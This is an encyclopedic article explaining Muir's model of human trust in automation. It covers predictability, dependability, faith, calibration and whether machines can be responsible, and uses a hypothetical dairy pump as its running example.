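# Muir's model of trust in automation: predictability, dependability, faith and the criterion of competence

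## Why an operator's trust in a machine matters

Muir's model of trust in automation is a psychological account of when people who oversee an automated process leave it to run and when they take manual control. Bonnie Muir developed it at the University of Toronto in the 1980s and published it in papers in 1987, 1994 and 1996, the last with the engineering psychologist Neville Moray. She adapted two existing theories of trust between people, one from sociology and one from social psychology, to machines. The model covers what a person expects of a machine and the grounds for that expectation (predictability, dependability and faith). Muir also claimed that each person judges a machine untrustworthy when its competence falls below a certain level, which differs from person to person. The model belongs to human factors, the study of how well people and equipment fit together. Muir tested it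 on a simulated dairy plant.

### An operator and a pump

In a plant that pasteurizes milk, a pump moves raw milk through equipment that heats it. The operator can let a controller set the pump's rate automatically or switch to manual and set it by hand. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, gave student operators this choice when repeating Muir's experiments on a newly programmed plant.

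This is supervisory control, in which a person monitors an automated process and steps in when needed. The term is based on an analogy with managing staff. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) describe a supervisor who gives general directions to subordinates, who turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. They divide the supervisor's work into five steps. At the dairy, the operator plans how much milk to process, instructs the controller, monitors the flow, intervenes if something looks wrong, and learns from the result. In "Ironies of Automation", Bainbridge (1983) describes the operator's remaining work more starkly, as checking that the automatic system is working and, if it is not, taking over or calling someone more experienced.

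Operators need trust because they cannot see everything a machine does. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that nobody can follow every event in a complex, semiautonomous system at once, and that a supervisor with access to all the relevant facts might still be unable to weigh them. An operator's decisions about a machine, such as a pump, therefore depend partly on what the operator believes it will do unwatched.

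That belief can be wrong in either direction. Suppose the automatic controller keeps the pump within two litres a minute of the required rate, and the operator, working by hand, keeps it within five. An operator who sees a flicker on the flow display and switches to manual then controls the pump less accurately and has less attention to spare for the heater. Now suppose the controller develops a fault and runs the pump ten litres a minute too slow. The operator would do better by hand, and the plant loses output every minute the pump stays on automatic. Later researchers, following Parasuraman and Riley (1997), call the first error disuse, when people reject automation that would have served them, and the second misuse, when they rely on it too much.

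Disuse can waste an operator's time even before they switch to manual control. Sheridan and Hennessy note that an operator who does not trust a system may spend a great deal of time checking its low-level functions, whether or not the distrust is justified. Past some point, they add, the operator will prefer to do the task alone and will be more efficient that way. Taking over from a good pump can therefore be reasonable for an operator who wrongly believes it needs constant checking, because the checking would cancel out the labour saved.

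Operators can misuse a machine even when it works properly. Sheridan and Hennessy cite 1982 work by Wood in which relative novices sometimes chose to let a computer algorithm do a task for them, even though readily available evidence showed that they were better and faster at it themselves.

The stakes are higher outside the laboratory. Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004) opens with an Airbus A320 whose pilots trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it flew the aircraft into a crash. In the second case, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. As an example of too little trust, the review cites paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

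These cases show that the errors have serious consequences. They are weaker evidence that trust caused the errors, because excessive trust was inferred afterwards from the crew's failure to act, and a missed fault can have other explanations. EUROCONTROL's *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* (2003), a literature review for European air traffic management, reports Moray's argument that it is rational to look less often at a system that rarely fails, and that even a person who samples the displays at the best possible rate will miss some faults. Moray reanalysed a much-cited experiment on "complacent" operators and concluded that they had most probably been monitoring optimally. To distinguish an operator who trusted too much from one who was sensibly looking elsewhere, a researcher needs evidence of the operator's beliefs that is independent of their actions.

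### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust, trustworthiness and reliance are easily confused. Trust is a person's expectation that a machine will do its job. Trustworthiness is how well the machine actually merits that expectation. Reliance is the behaviour of leaving the task to the machine instead of doing it by hand.

An operator's trust in a machine, the machine's reliability and the operator's use of its automation can each change independently. Two operators of the same pump, with the same fault record, may trust it to different degrees. An operator may trust the pump and still run it manually, perhaps because switching modes takes more effort than it saves or because there is no time to engage the controller (Lee and See give both reasons). Another may seriously doubt the pump but leave it on automatic because the heater needs attention. Self-confidence, meaning the operator's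 confidence in doing the task by hand, also affects use. Someone who only partly trusts the pump but has no confidence in controlling it manually will leave it on automatic.

Sheridan and Hennessy insisted that the perceived trustworthiness of a machine, rather than its actual trustworthiness, determines how the operator behaves. Muir made the same distinction in the formal definition of 1994, which *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* reproduces. It defines trust as an expectation that is "related to, but is not necessarily isomorphic with, objective measures" of the qualities expected.

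The literature does not always separate trust from trustworthiness or from use. Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, observes that some papers treat trustworthiness as an objective property of the automation while others treat it as a subjective judgment, and that people often confuse the two. But Sheridan defines trust as a propensity to accept vulnerability and unpredictability and to use the automation nevertheless, and allows actual use to serve as the measure. This makes reliance part of trust. If using a machine counts as trusting it, Muir's claim that operators use the machines they trust is true by definition, and no experiment can support it. Testing the claim requires measuring trust and use separately.

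Psychologists call trust an intervening variable. EUROCONTROL's *Guidelines* explain that trust "intervenes" between certain conditions and certain behaviours, and that nobody can observe it directly, so researchers infer it from what they can observe. For the pump, the conditions are its run of good and bad performance, and the behaviour is the operator's switching between automatic and manual. Researchers assume a state of trust to explain why the pump's performance leads to the switching. As evidence of that trust, they can ask the operator to rate it on a scale, or they can record how often the operator uses the automation and checks up on it.

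Behaviour and ratings are both fallible measures of trust. Behaviour is ambiguous for the reasons just given, and the *Guidelines* allow inference from it only where researchers have established unequivocally how the behaviour relates to the automation. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998), in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, objected that earlier questionnaires, including Muir and Moray's, took their items from the researchers' theories and not from any empirical study of what people mean by trust. Operators asked to rate a pump's dependability will do so even if they had never thought about it before. This is a practical concern. In Britain, the authorities ran extensive trials of Short-term Conflict Alert before air traffic controllers began using it in 1996, and surveyed the controllers in detail afterwards. According to the *Guidelines*,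 the reports dealt with nuisance alerts, effectiveness, training and displays, but none of them used the word "trust".

The case for trust as an intervening variable is stronger when researchers record ratings and behaviour separately and find that they are correlated. In *Trust in automation. Part II*, Muir and Moray (1996) found that the more operators said they trusted the automation, the more they used it and the less they monitored it. This correlation doesn't establish that trust causes use, since an operator who keeps the pump on automatic also sees more of its work and may come to trust it for that reason. But ratings and behaviour could easily have turned out to be unrelated, so the link between them is an empirical finding rather than true by definition.

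### Calibration

Once trust and trustworthiness are separate quantities, one can ask how well they match. That match is calibration. Lee and See call it overtrust when a person's trust exceeds what the machine can do, and distrust when it falls short. (Muir and Moray use "distrust" more loosely, for low trust of any kind, deserved or not.)

Good calibration is therefore a different goal from high trust. An operator who expects little of a bad pump is well calibrated, and so is one who knows exactly when a mediocre pump can be left alone. Controllers' trust in the British conflict alert seems to have been of the second kind. The alert belonged to a class of aids that controllers had come to accept and rely on despite known reliability problems. The *Guidelines* attribute this to controllers understanding the limits of such tools and clearly seeing their benefits.

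An operator with poorly calibrated trust can still choose correctly between automatic and manual control, because the right choice also depends on the operator's own skill. Suppose a pump holds its target 90 per cent of the time and an operator believes the figure is 99. If the operator could manage only 70 per cent by hand, automatic is the right setting, and the excess trust does no harm for now. If the operator could manage 95, the same mistaken belief leads them to choose automatic when manual would be better.

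To measure calibration, a researcher must measure both the person's trust and the machine's performance, and performance is hard to measure outside a simulator. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (2026) states that users' trust must be compared with independent evidence of how the system performs. The study had no measure of performance, however, so it used people's own judgment of whether their trust fitted the system. Both ratings therefore came from the same person, and somebody who trusts a system too much will presumably also report that the trust is well placed. In a simulated plant, the experimenter knows the machine's performance because they decide how badly the pump will behave.

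Sheridan and Hennessy expected calibration to improve with time so long as the system gives reasonable feedback. They thought novices' reluctance to trust a new system was usually appropriate, at least in part, because novices are themselves unreliable. They admitted that the evidence conflicted, because Wood's novices had handed their work to an inferior algorithm.

### From Sheridan's suggestion to Muir's papers

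The idea that trust governs the use of automation is older than Muir's work. Lee and See trace it to Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who argued in 1975 and again in 1984 that trust may mediate between people and automation much as it does between one person and another. The 1984 text is the report with Hennessy, which came out of a two-day workshop in Sarasota, Florida, in February 1983. Sheridan chaired the workshop, and Moray, then at Toronto, was one of the nine experts. The report's pages on trust contain no experiment and little theory. They end with a recommendation that researchers study the criteria for trust to develop a theory of it for supervisory control.

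Muir's 1987 paper examined trust in decision aids, computer systems that recommend a course of action to a person who then decides. It drew on theories of trust between people and argued that designers should aim for calibrated trust rather than trust itself. Muir's experiments followed in a 1989 doctoral thesis at Toronto. EUROCONTROL's *Guidelines* trace the start of empirical research on trust between people and machines to Moray's group there, and to Muir's doctoral work in particular.

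Journal publication took much longer. Part I, published in 1994, presents the theory. Muir combined the sociologist Bernard Barber's account of what trust means with the psychologists Rempel, Holmes and Zanna's account of how trust grows between partners, in a grid of expectations at different stages of experience. Part II, written with Moray and published in 1996, reports two experiments that test the model.

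Muir ran her thesis experiments before John Lee and Moray studied trust in a semi-automatic pasteurization plant. Lee and Moray built on her work but published in 1992, four years before Part II appeared. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee's 1992 thesis under Moray at the University of Illinois, continued the work with four further experiments and added the operator's self-confidence as a second influence on the choice between automatic and manual. Because the 1996 paper reports the earlier research, findings in it that differ from Lee and Moray's are not corrections of theirs.

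A second confusion is between Muir's definition of trust and Lee and See's. Lee and See (2004) defined trust as an attitude: a person who is vulnerable and uncertain of the outcome expects an agent to help achieve his or her goals. Recent authors quote this definition most readily, but some recent papers credit it to Muir, among them Thorne (2024), *Understanding and Evaluating Trust in Generative AI and Large Language Models*, which concerns spreadsheet formulas written by AI. The error matters a little because the definitions differ. Lee and See chose the word "attitude" to place trust in a sequence that runs from beliefs through attitudes and intentions to behaviour, and they considered vulnerability essential to trust. Muir defined trust as an expectation, and most of the definition lists what the person expects. Vulnerability is not on that list, nor is it among the six components that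 Jian and colleagues count in Muir and Moray's model.

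## What people expect of a machine: persistence, competence and responsibility

Muir took her list of expectations from Barber, who argued in 1983 that trust between people consists of expecting persistence, competence and responsibility. Persistence means that the world will go on working as it has. A patient about to have an operation expects that an anaesthetic that put people to sleep yesterday will do so today, and that strangers in the hospital will go on behaving decently. Competence, or in Barber's phrase "technically competent role performance", means that the surgeon will operate well. Responsibility, which Barber called fiduciary responsibility, means that people who have a duty to us will show, in the words that Lee and See quote from Barber, "a special concern for other's interests above their own". The patient therefore expects the surgeon not to recommend an operation merely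 because it pays.

Competence and responsibility do not always go together, since a brilliant surgeon may be greedy and a scrupulous one clumsy. Responsibility also concerns the surgeon's power over the patient, who cannot supervise the operation while under anaesthetic.

Muir applied each expectation to machines. Persistence kept its meaning, so the operator of a milk plant expects steam to keep heating milk and pipes to keep holding it. Abbass, Petraki and colleagues (2015), in *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis*, note that this expectation lets people form a mental model of a physical process and predict from it. Competence came to mean how well the machine does its job. Responsibility was harder to translate because Muir took it to mean the expectation that motives are reliable, and a machine such as a pump has no motives.

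She also wrote her definition as a sum. In the notation of *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, *i* is the person and *j* is the machine (or other person) in question. In words, the formula is:

*i*'s trust in *j* = *i*'s expectation of persistence + *i*'s expectation of *j*'s competence + *i*'s expectation of *j*'s responsibility

Only the last two terms, competence and responsibility, refer to *j*, the machine being trusted. Persistence concerns the world at large, so it adds the same amount to an operator's trust in each of two pumps and cannot explain why the operator prefers one. It matters when the operator doubts the background conditions. After an earthquake, for example, an operator may distrust every machine in the building.

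If trust were a plain sum of the three expectations, an operator could place a lot of trust in a machine they considered incompetent. Suppose an operator rates each expectation from 0 to 10 and gives a pump 10 for persistence, 10 for responsibility and 0 for competence. The total is 20 out of 30, even though the operator believes the pump cannot pump. Muir allowed for this by proposing, as a hypothesis, a regression model with a separate weight for each expectation, for the product of each pair and for the product of all three. If the product of all three carries most of the weight, a pump rated 0 for competence gets almost no trust.

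### Kinds of competence

Barber divided competence into expert knowledge, technical facility and everyday routine performance. Muir combined this division with a classification of human behaviour that the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen published in 1983. Skill-based behaviour is smooth, practised action that needs little attention, such as steering a car along a straight road. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognizes a familiar situation and applies a stored procedure, such as stopping at a red light. Knowledge-based behaviour is reasoning from an understanding of how things work when no procedure fits, as when a driver must find another route around a closed bridge.

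Abbass and colleagues match expert knowledge with knowledge-based behaviour, technical facility with rule-based behaviour, and routine performance with skill-based behaviour. The match is loose in places, since a surgeon's facility with a scalpel is surely closer to Rasmussen's skill-based behaviour than to his rule-based behaviour. But Rasmussen's scheme is easier to apply to machines, because it depends on the kind of situation the machine can handle.

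The pump controller in Lee's simulated dairy shows how a machine can be competent in one of these senses and not in another. In automatic mode, it matches the pump's rate to the rate at which raw milk arrives. If a worn part makes the pump waver around every rate the controller sets, its skill-based competence is poor, but its rule-based competence is intact because it still sets the right rate. Suppose a mechanic replaces the part and the steam supply later weakens. In Lee's plant, milk that leaves the heater below 70 degrees Celsius goes back to the vat to be heated again. An operator who understands the plant would slow the pump to give the milk longer in the heater. A controller with only the one rule keeps pumping at the rate of arrival, so underheated milk keeps returning to the vat. Its skill-based and rule-based competence are both intact, but it lacks the knowledge-based competence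 to detect that the rule no longer fits.

An operator who says that the pump is competent may therefore mean several things. Lee's questionnaire, adapted from Muir and Moray's, asked how far the pump performed its function properly and how far it produced the requested flow rates. These questions are mostly about skill, so we can learn little from findings about "competence" in such experiments about how people judge a machine's ability to handle situations it has no rule for.

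### Muir's 1994 table

Barber's account covers what people expect but not how their grounds for expecting it change as they gain experience. Muir adds those grounds as the columns of a grid, taking them from Rempel, Holmes and Zanna. Lee's thesis reproduces the grid, and the paraphrase of it below replaces Muir's *j* with "the machine".

| Expectation | Predictability (of acts) | Dependability (of dispositions) | Faith (in motives) |
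|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence: physical | Events obey natural laws | Nature is lawful | Natural laws will not change |
| Persistence: biological | Human life has lasted so far | Human survival follows laws | Human life will go on |
| Persistence: moral | People and computers behave "decently" | People and computers are "decent" by nature | People and computers will stay "decent" |
| Competence | The machine behaves predictably | The machine is dependable by nature | The machine will stay dependable |
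| Responsibility | The machine consistently acts responsibly | The machine is responsible by nature | The machine will stay responsible |

Each row is something a person expects, and each column is the basis for expecting it at one level of experience. Each cell gives an example of a belief that a person at that level might have.

An operator with a new pump illustrates the competence row. In the first days, the operator can judge the pump only by its individual acts. It reached the requested rate at nine o'clock and again at ten, so the operator comes to expect the same at eleven. After some weeks, the operator stops keeping count and thinks of it as a good pump. This belief is about the machine as a whole, and one bad reading will not necessarily overturn it. Then the dairy starts to process cream, which is thicker than milk and new to the pump. If the operator expects the pump to cope,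 past readings cannot fully justify that expectation, and it belongs in the column that Muir called faith.

The wording of the competence row is a little strange. Its first cell concerns predictable behaviour, but a pump that always runs 10 per cent too fast is predictable and does its job badly. (An operator who knows about the error can compensate by setting a lower speed, so predictability is still useful.) The faith column is supposed to concern motives, but its competence cell contains only a forecast that the machine will stay dependable. For an ordinary machine, nothing in the competence row depends on motives, whereas the responsibility row does depend on them.

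### Can a machine be responsible?

A pump has no obligations, so it is hard to see how it could have "a responsible nature". Philosophers have raised this objection to talk of trust in machines generally. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) distinguishes predictive expectations, which are based on evidence of past performance, from normative ones, which are based on a belief about the other party's motives and commitments. It reports the view that trust requires normative expectations and that it is a mistake to have them about a machine.

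According to Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020), a normative account of trust requires the trusted party to understand what the other person expects, be free to do otherwise and be a proper target of blame. Ryan's example is a friend who asks you to keep a secret, which turns out to be that he is holding a kidnapped politician in his basement. You can understand what he expects of you and decide that you ought to break his trust. A pump can do neither, so when it stops, the operator is let down but not betrayed. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) draws the same contrast between technology and people, on the ground that moral considerations do not influence what technology does.

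Muir's model can accommodate part of this objection because it describes what operators expect, and people can expect things of a machine that it cannot give. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) similarly notes that users' perceptions do not establish that a machine has the intentions or moral commitments they attribute to it. Whether operators expect responsibility from machines is therefore an empirical question, and the evidence is mixed. Jian and colleagues had 120 students rate how closely 96 words were related to trust or distrust. Some students thought of trust between people, others of trust in automated systems and others of trust in general, and the words linked to trust were similar in all three cases. This shows a shared vocabulary, but it does not show that people think machines have duties. Research by Malle and Ullman, which *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026)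 describes, found that everyday trust words fall into two groups, performance trust (reliable, capable) and moral trust (sincere, ethical). People tend to care about performance when they deal with machines.

Even if some operators do expect responsibility from a pump, this defence raises a problem for calibration, which requires trust to match some fact about the machine. An operator's expectation of competence can match the pump's record, but if pumps cannot have duties, no fact about the pump could make an expectation of responsibility correct.

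A better reply is that people expect responsibility from those behind the machine. Abbass and colleagues argue that when a machine fails, people see its manufacturer as untrustworthy for supplying an unreliable machine, and not strictly the machine itself, since it has no free will. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024) treats talk of trusting an AI tool as a metaphor for trusting those who design or use it. *Adaptable robots, ethics, and trust* (2024), an interview study, offers some support, though weak, because the relevant remarks concern a hypothetical cloakroom where robots store jackets. One participant trusted the theatre to provide good customer service and said this was "not my trust of the robots themselves". Another assumed that if a robot fetched the wrong jacket, a person would be there to put it right.

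Lee and See place Barber's responsibility under purpose, their term for the degree to which people are using the automation as its designers intended. They suggest that whether operators credit a machine with good intentions often depends on whether anyone has told them what the designer intended.

On this reply, an operator's expectation of responsibility can be accurate or inaccurate, because a manufacturer can put its customers' interests first or fail to. The reply also changes Muir's model, in which *j* is the same party throughout the sum. If responsibility belongs to the manufacturer and competence to the pump, the operator is judging two parties and may judge them differently, since an honest firm may build a bad pump.

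Another reply, drawn from Abbass and colleagues' reading of Barber, is that people have to rely on the other party's moral obligations when they cannot evaluate its technical competence. A patient who knows no surgery is in this position, but a pump operator usually isn't, because the flow display shows whether the pump is hitting its target. An operator using a decision aid, the subject of Muir's 1987 paper, may have no way to check the advice, and can only ask who built the system and whether they had reason to cut corners. Trust again depends on the makers, though not necessarily on any particular person among them. Lee and See cite the finding that people trust engineers because of the education and regulation behind the profession, whatever the individual engineer's ability.

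Some philosophers think machines themselves could be responsible. *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* (2021) argues that moral agency comes in degrees, and that a robot becomes morally responsible once it can reliably follow moral norms, including those of a social role. A pump falls far short of this. Even a robot nurse would qualify by reliably meeting a standard, which makes responsibility look like a kind of competence.

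*Contextual Trust* (2023) sets out the theory of Buechner and Tavani, who accept that we cannot simply ascribe responsibility to artificial agents. They point instead to the default expectations that strangers in a community have of one another. These expectations concern a "generic individual", who may stand in for a real person, a group or a computer network. This fits the way people expect fair treatment from, say, a bank's computer system without having any employee in mind. But these expectations don't settle who is responsible for the system when it goes wrong.

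Laboratory researchers have mostly measured responsibility without reference to duties or interests. On Lee's questionnaire, operators rated responsibility by how far the pump performed the task it was designed to do in the system and how far it maintained the system volume. The competence item differed mainly in scope, covering the pump's own flow rate rather than its contribution to the plant. Lee's operators hardly separated the two, and their ratings of competence and responsibility correlated at 0.79 over the whole experiment and at 0.97 in one condition. Responsibility predicted overall trust better than competence did in eight of Lee's nine conditions, whereas Muir and Moray had found competence the better predictor. Given the wording, neither result bears on whether people hold pumps to moral duties.

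The responsibility row is then left with two expectations, that the machine serves the purpose it was built for and that whoever built it had the user's interests in mind. Only the second is responsibility in Barber's sense, and a machine can meet the first without it. For example, a manufacturer might program a controller to run the pump gently to save on warranty repairs, even though this reduces the dairy's output. The pump would be doing what its designers intended, and an operator who knew the design could truthfully give it full marks on Lee's responsibility item. *Trustworthy AI* (2024) raises the same problem for a system designed to recommend things to watch, which may do this perfectly and still promote conspiracy theories.

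*AI, Trust, and Teaming* describes a weapon system that is less effective at strikes only because it has safeguards, which are meant to make it more moral or to show that the people deploying it respect the laws of war. An officer who judged the system by competence alone would trust it less because of these safeguards.

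## Predictability, dependability and faith

The columns of Muir's grid come from research on couples. In a 1985 paper, Rempel, Holmes and Zanna surveyed people in established relationships to find out what trust in a particular partner consists of. Until then, psychologists had mostly studied people's trust in others generally, as a personality trait.

### Trust between partners

*Trust Scale* (Rempel, Holmes and Zanna, 1985) contains 17 statements about a partner, and respondents rate their agreement with each on a seven-point scale from −3 to 3. Five statements measure predictability, meaning how consistent the partner's specific behaviour has been, such as "My partner behaves in a very consistent manner." Another five measure dependability, the qualities of character that justify confidence when one could get hurt. The remaining seven measure faith, the confidence that the partner will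 be caring and responsive in an uncertain future. One of these is about whether the partner would be concerned for the respondent's welfare if the couple faced an important decision in a situation new to them.

One dependability statement is that the partner would not cheat even with the opportunity and no chance of being caught. It shows why a record of behaviour is not enough, since a partner who has never had a chance to cheat has the same clean record as one who has refused many, and only the refusals are evidence of fidelity.

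The answers were consistent with three separate components. Forty years later, Rempel's *A Journey to Understand Trust in Interpersonal Relationships* describes them as levels of abstraction, from concrete behaviour through stable dispositions to a feeling of security about the partner's motives. Faith correlated most strongly with love and happiness. It was also the only component tied to the belief that the partner's motives were intrinsic, meaning roughly that the partner valued the relationship for its own sake. Rempel now calls the study seriously under-powered, with too few participants, and treats the results as preliminary.

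A larger study, *The Constructs of Trust in Close Interpersonal Relationships*, supports the division. It found the same three components in responses to the *Trust Scale* from 605 participants, who ranged from undergraduates to retired people. When the analysis also included their answers to a second questionnaire, a fourth component appeared, benevolence. The number of components evidently depends on what researchers ask. Campbell and Stanton, in a review of research on romantic relationships, leave out predictability and describe trust as perceptions of a partner's dependability and faith in the relationship's future.

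The wording of the 1985 statements may also have helped to separate predictability from dependability and faith. Four of the five statements about predictability are negative ("My partner is very unpredictable"), while all twelve about dependability and faith are positive. Razin and Feigh (2023), in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, a review of questionnaires about trust in automation, warn that mixing positive and negative wording can make one attitude look like two. The larger study used the same statements, so it can't rule out this effect.

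### The same components in a machine

In Muir's version, predictability is the perceived consistency of a machine's individual acts. An operator can judge it by watching.

Dependability is the perceived disposition of the machine as a whole to be counted on. A disposition is a tendency that shows only in certain conditions. For example, a pump may tend to hold its rate when the inlet pressure falls, but an operator who has watched it for a thousand hours at steady pressure has not seen it do so. The operator has excellent evidence of the pump's predictability but little of its dependability. Judging dependability still relies on the machine's behavior, but the operator has to infer a lasting quality from it, and the best evidence comes from situations where the machine might well have failed.

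Faith concerns future situations that past evidence does not cover. Cui, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale*, give Muir and Moray's definition of faith as the degree to which the operator believes that the system will cope with other system states in the future. The operator cannot settle this from the system's past behavior or from a disposition inferred from that behavior, since a new situation may depend on a different disposition.

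Muir expected operators to form the components of trust in the order predictability, dependability, faith. *Revisiting Trust in Machines* points out that her results with Moray suggested the opposite order.

Of the three components, faith changed most when Muir adapted the model from partners to machines. Between partners, faith concerns motives as well as the future, and motives seem to matter a great deal. Miller and Rempel followed couples for two years and found that trust rose or fell with people's willingness to credit their partner with good motives, even when they felt the partner had behaved badly. How people interpreted the behaviour mattered more than the behaviour itself. A pump has no motives to interpret, so faith in Muir's model still concerns an uncertain future but no longer involves caring. The strong link between faith and love is therefore no reason to expect faith to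 matter most to a pump operator.

### Four machines

Four imaginary machines in the dairy show how well the definitions work.

- The fast pump always runs 10 per cent above the rate the operator sets.
- The erratic pump is exact, except that in about one minute in a thousand, with no pattern, it runs at some quite different rate.
- The untried pump has never failed, but it has only ever moved milk and must now move cream.
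- The scheduler is a computer program that recommends pump rates. Its recommendations work well, but the operator cannot follow its calculations.

Assume that the operator knows all this, so that perception and fact agree.

| Machine | Predictability | Dependability | Faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast pump | Yes | Depends on what its job is | Open: the error may change in new conditions |
| Erratic pump | Depends on the time span | Depends on what a fault costs | Open: the faults may have an unknown cause |
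| Untried pump | Yes, with milk | Yes, with milk | Open: depends on how far cream resembles milk |
| Scheduler | Its results, but not its recommendations | Yes, on its record | Open: the operator cannot tell where its limits lie |

The fast pump reliably delivers a tenth more than its setting, so an operator can compensate by choosing a lower setting. The pump is undependable if its job is to match the number on the dial, but perfectly dependable if its job is to help an operator who knows about the error. Lee and See cite a finding by Riley that people rely on faulty automation when they know about the fault beforehand, which suggests that some operators take the second view.

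Consistency alone is not trust. Rempel observes that it makes sense to speak of "trusting" an enemy to do harm, though most people would call the enemy untrustworthy. He therefore uses "distrust" for a confident expectation of a bad outcome and "low trust" for the lack of any confident expectation. In these terms, an operator who has not learned to correct for the fast pump distrusts it, while an operator would have low trust in a pump whose rate varied unpredictably all day.

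The erratic pump is harder to classify. If faults in different minutes are independent, the chance of one in the next minute is 0.1 per cent. The chance of at least one in an eight-hour shift of 480 minutes is 1 − 0.999⁴⁸⁰, or about 38 per cent. Over a week of five shifts, it is about 91 per cent. The pump's behaviour is highly consistent, since 999 minutes in a thousand are alike, but the operator cannot foresee which minute will differ.

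Muir's definition leaves out the consequences of a failure, but they determine whether the erratic pump is dependable. If a minute of malfunction only sends some underheated milk back to the vat, most operators would count on the pump. If it ruined the day's production, they probably wouldn't, even if the faults were just as rare. The erratic pump is far more accurate on average than the fast pump, but operators cannot correct for its errors by changing the setting. That difference seems to affect people's trust. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large constant one.

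Suppose the untried pump has run on milk for 300 days without a failure. A pump with a 1 per cent chance of failing on any day would produce such a record about one time in twenty, so a failure rate much above 1 per cent is unlikely. This reasoning holds only for days like those 300, so it puts no limit on the chance of failure with cream.

Cream is clearly a new situation for the pump, but tomorrow's milk will also differ slightly in temperature and fat from any it has moved before. If every difference made a situation new, all expectations about the future would be faith rather than predictability. If only large differences count, the definition is incomplete, because it doesn't specify how large they must be.

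"Predictable" has two meanings when applied to the scheduler. The operator would often guess its next recommendation wrongly, but would rightly predict that the recommendation will work. On its record, the scheduler is dependable, but when the steam supply weakens, the operator cannot know whether the calculations allow for that. Faith in the scheduler has less to support it than faith in the untried pump, since anyone who knows how a pump works can at least reason about how a thicker liquid will affect it.

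### Reliability, familiarity and understanding

The *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* class reliability, which is how often a machine performs as required, as a property of the automation. Predictability and dependability, like trust, belong to the operator, and they can differ from reliability even when the operator perceives everything correctly. The fast pump is completely unreliable by this definition because it never delivers the set rate, but it is almost perfectly predictable.

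Researchers use the word "reliability" loosely. Rempel, recalling the 1985 study, calls the middle component "Reliability", though the scale itself calls it dependability. Lee and See's table of earlier research lists the same study's components as reliability, dependability and faith, with reliability replacing predictability. In Madsen and Gregor's 2000 questionnaire about trust in computers, perceived reliability meant repeated, consistent functioning, which is close to Muir's predictability. Anyone comparing findings about "reliability" therefore has to check the statements that people rated.

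Familiarity is how much experience, good or bad, a person has had with a machine, so an operator can be very familiar with a pump that works badly. The students in Jian and colleagues' research put familiarity among the five words most closely related to trust in automated systems. But when other participants compared words with one another, familiarity formed its own group, not only for trust in automated systems but also for trust in people and trust in general. Körber, who published a questionnaire on trust in automation in 2019, treats familiarity as an influence on trust rather than a part of it. This is better because, if familiarity counted as part of trust, an operator's trust score would rise as they spent more time with a bad machine.

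Understanding is knowledge of how a machine produces its results, and it is separate from the ability to predict what the machine will do. A commuter can predict the 8.05 train with no idea of how the signals work, and a mechanic can know exactly why a worn valve sticks but not when it will stick next. Madsen and Gregor combined the two by defining understandability as the ability to form a mental model of a system and predict its behaviour. Körber likewise paired understandability with predictability in a single dimension. A low score on such a dimension might reflect a lack of either one.

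### Is faith anything more than induction?

An operator who expects a pump to handle cream for the first time presumably reasons from how it has handled milk. This is ordinary induction from observed cases to unobserved ones, and predicting what the pump will do next always involves it too. Faith might therefore be just predictability based on weaker evidence.

A small calculation shows what this view misses. Suppose the pump has worked on 99 per cent of days with milk. One operator thinks it 80 per cent likely that cream is enough like milk for this record to apply, and would give the pump an even chance otherwise. The operator's expectation of success with cream is then:

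0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.89

Another operator, who has seen the same record, puts the chance that it applies to cream at only 40 per cent, so the same calculation gives about 0.70. The two operators agree completely about how the pump behaves with milk, but their estimates for cream differ by 19 points. The whole difference comes from how similar they judge the two liquids to be, which they could not have learned from any amount of experience with milk alone.

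So faith is induction, but it needs a premise that predictability and dependability do not supply. An operator can base that premise on knowledge of pumps, the maker's specifications and the experience of other dairies. "Faith" is in this respect an unfortunate word, because the operator may have reasoned carefully.

One could argue that a belief in dependability already includes faith. An operator who thinks "this is a good pump" may well mean that it would also be good with cream. Dependability and faith would then differ only in the range of conditions the operator has in mind, which Muir's definitions do not specify.

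There is some evidence that people can have faith in a machine before they have any record of its behavior. Lee and See report that operators who read a written description of the automation's purpose began with a high level of this kind of trust. They also describe research by Nass and Moon in which people thought that a specialist television set, such as one that showed only news, provided better content than a general one. People who have no experience of a machine cannot infer its trustworthiness from its past behavior, but they can still have grounds for trusting it, since a description may come from someone who knows the machine, and the label "specialist" is usually a fair clue to quality.

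Faith in a partner rests on the partner's motives, which are a sturdier basis than similarity because they extend to new cases in a way that a good record does not. A partner who cares about your welfare has a reason to help even in situations that neither of you has imagined. The nearest equivalent for a machine is its designer's intention. Knowing that the manufacturer built the pump for cream would justify raising the 40 per cent.

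### Performance, process and purpose

In 2004, Lee and See sorted the grounds of trust by the kind of information involved, using three headings from a 1992 paper by Lee and Moray. Performance is what the automation does and has done. Process is how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why it exists, which is connected with the designer's intent, as discussed under responsibility. These correspond roughly to predictability, dependability and faith, but they can develop in any order. A new operator can start by watching the pump, studying its control logic or reading what it is for.

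In this scheme, operators can also reason from one kind of information to another. They can infer a machine's methods from its performance, or estimate its performance from its methods, for example by working out how a pump's blades will handle cream. The designer's intent can suggest how the machine works, and the mechanism can suggest what the designer intended. Trust suffers when these inferences conflict with each other or with what the operator sees, as when the manual recommends a pump for cream and the pump clogs on its first day. According to Lee and See, trust can be quite stable when it rests on several kinds of information but can collapse easily when it rests on only one. Operators of the scheduler have only its performance to go on, so they might lose most of their trust in it after a single bad week.

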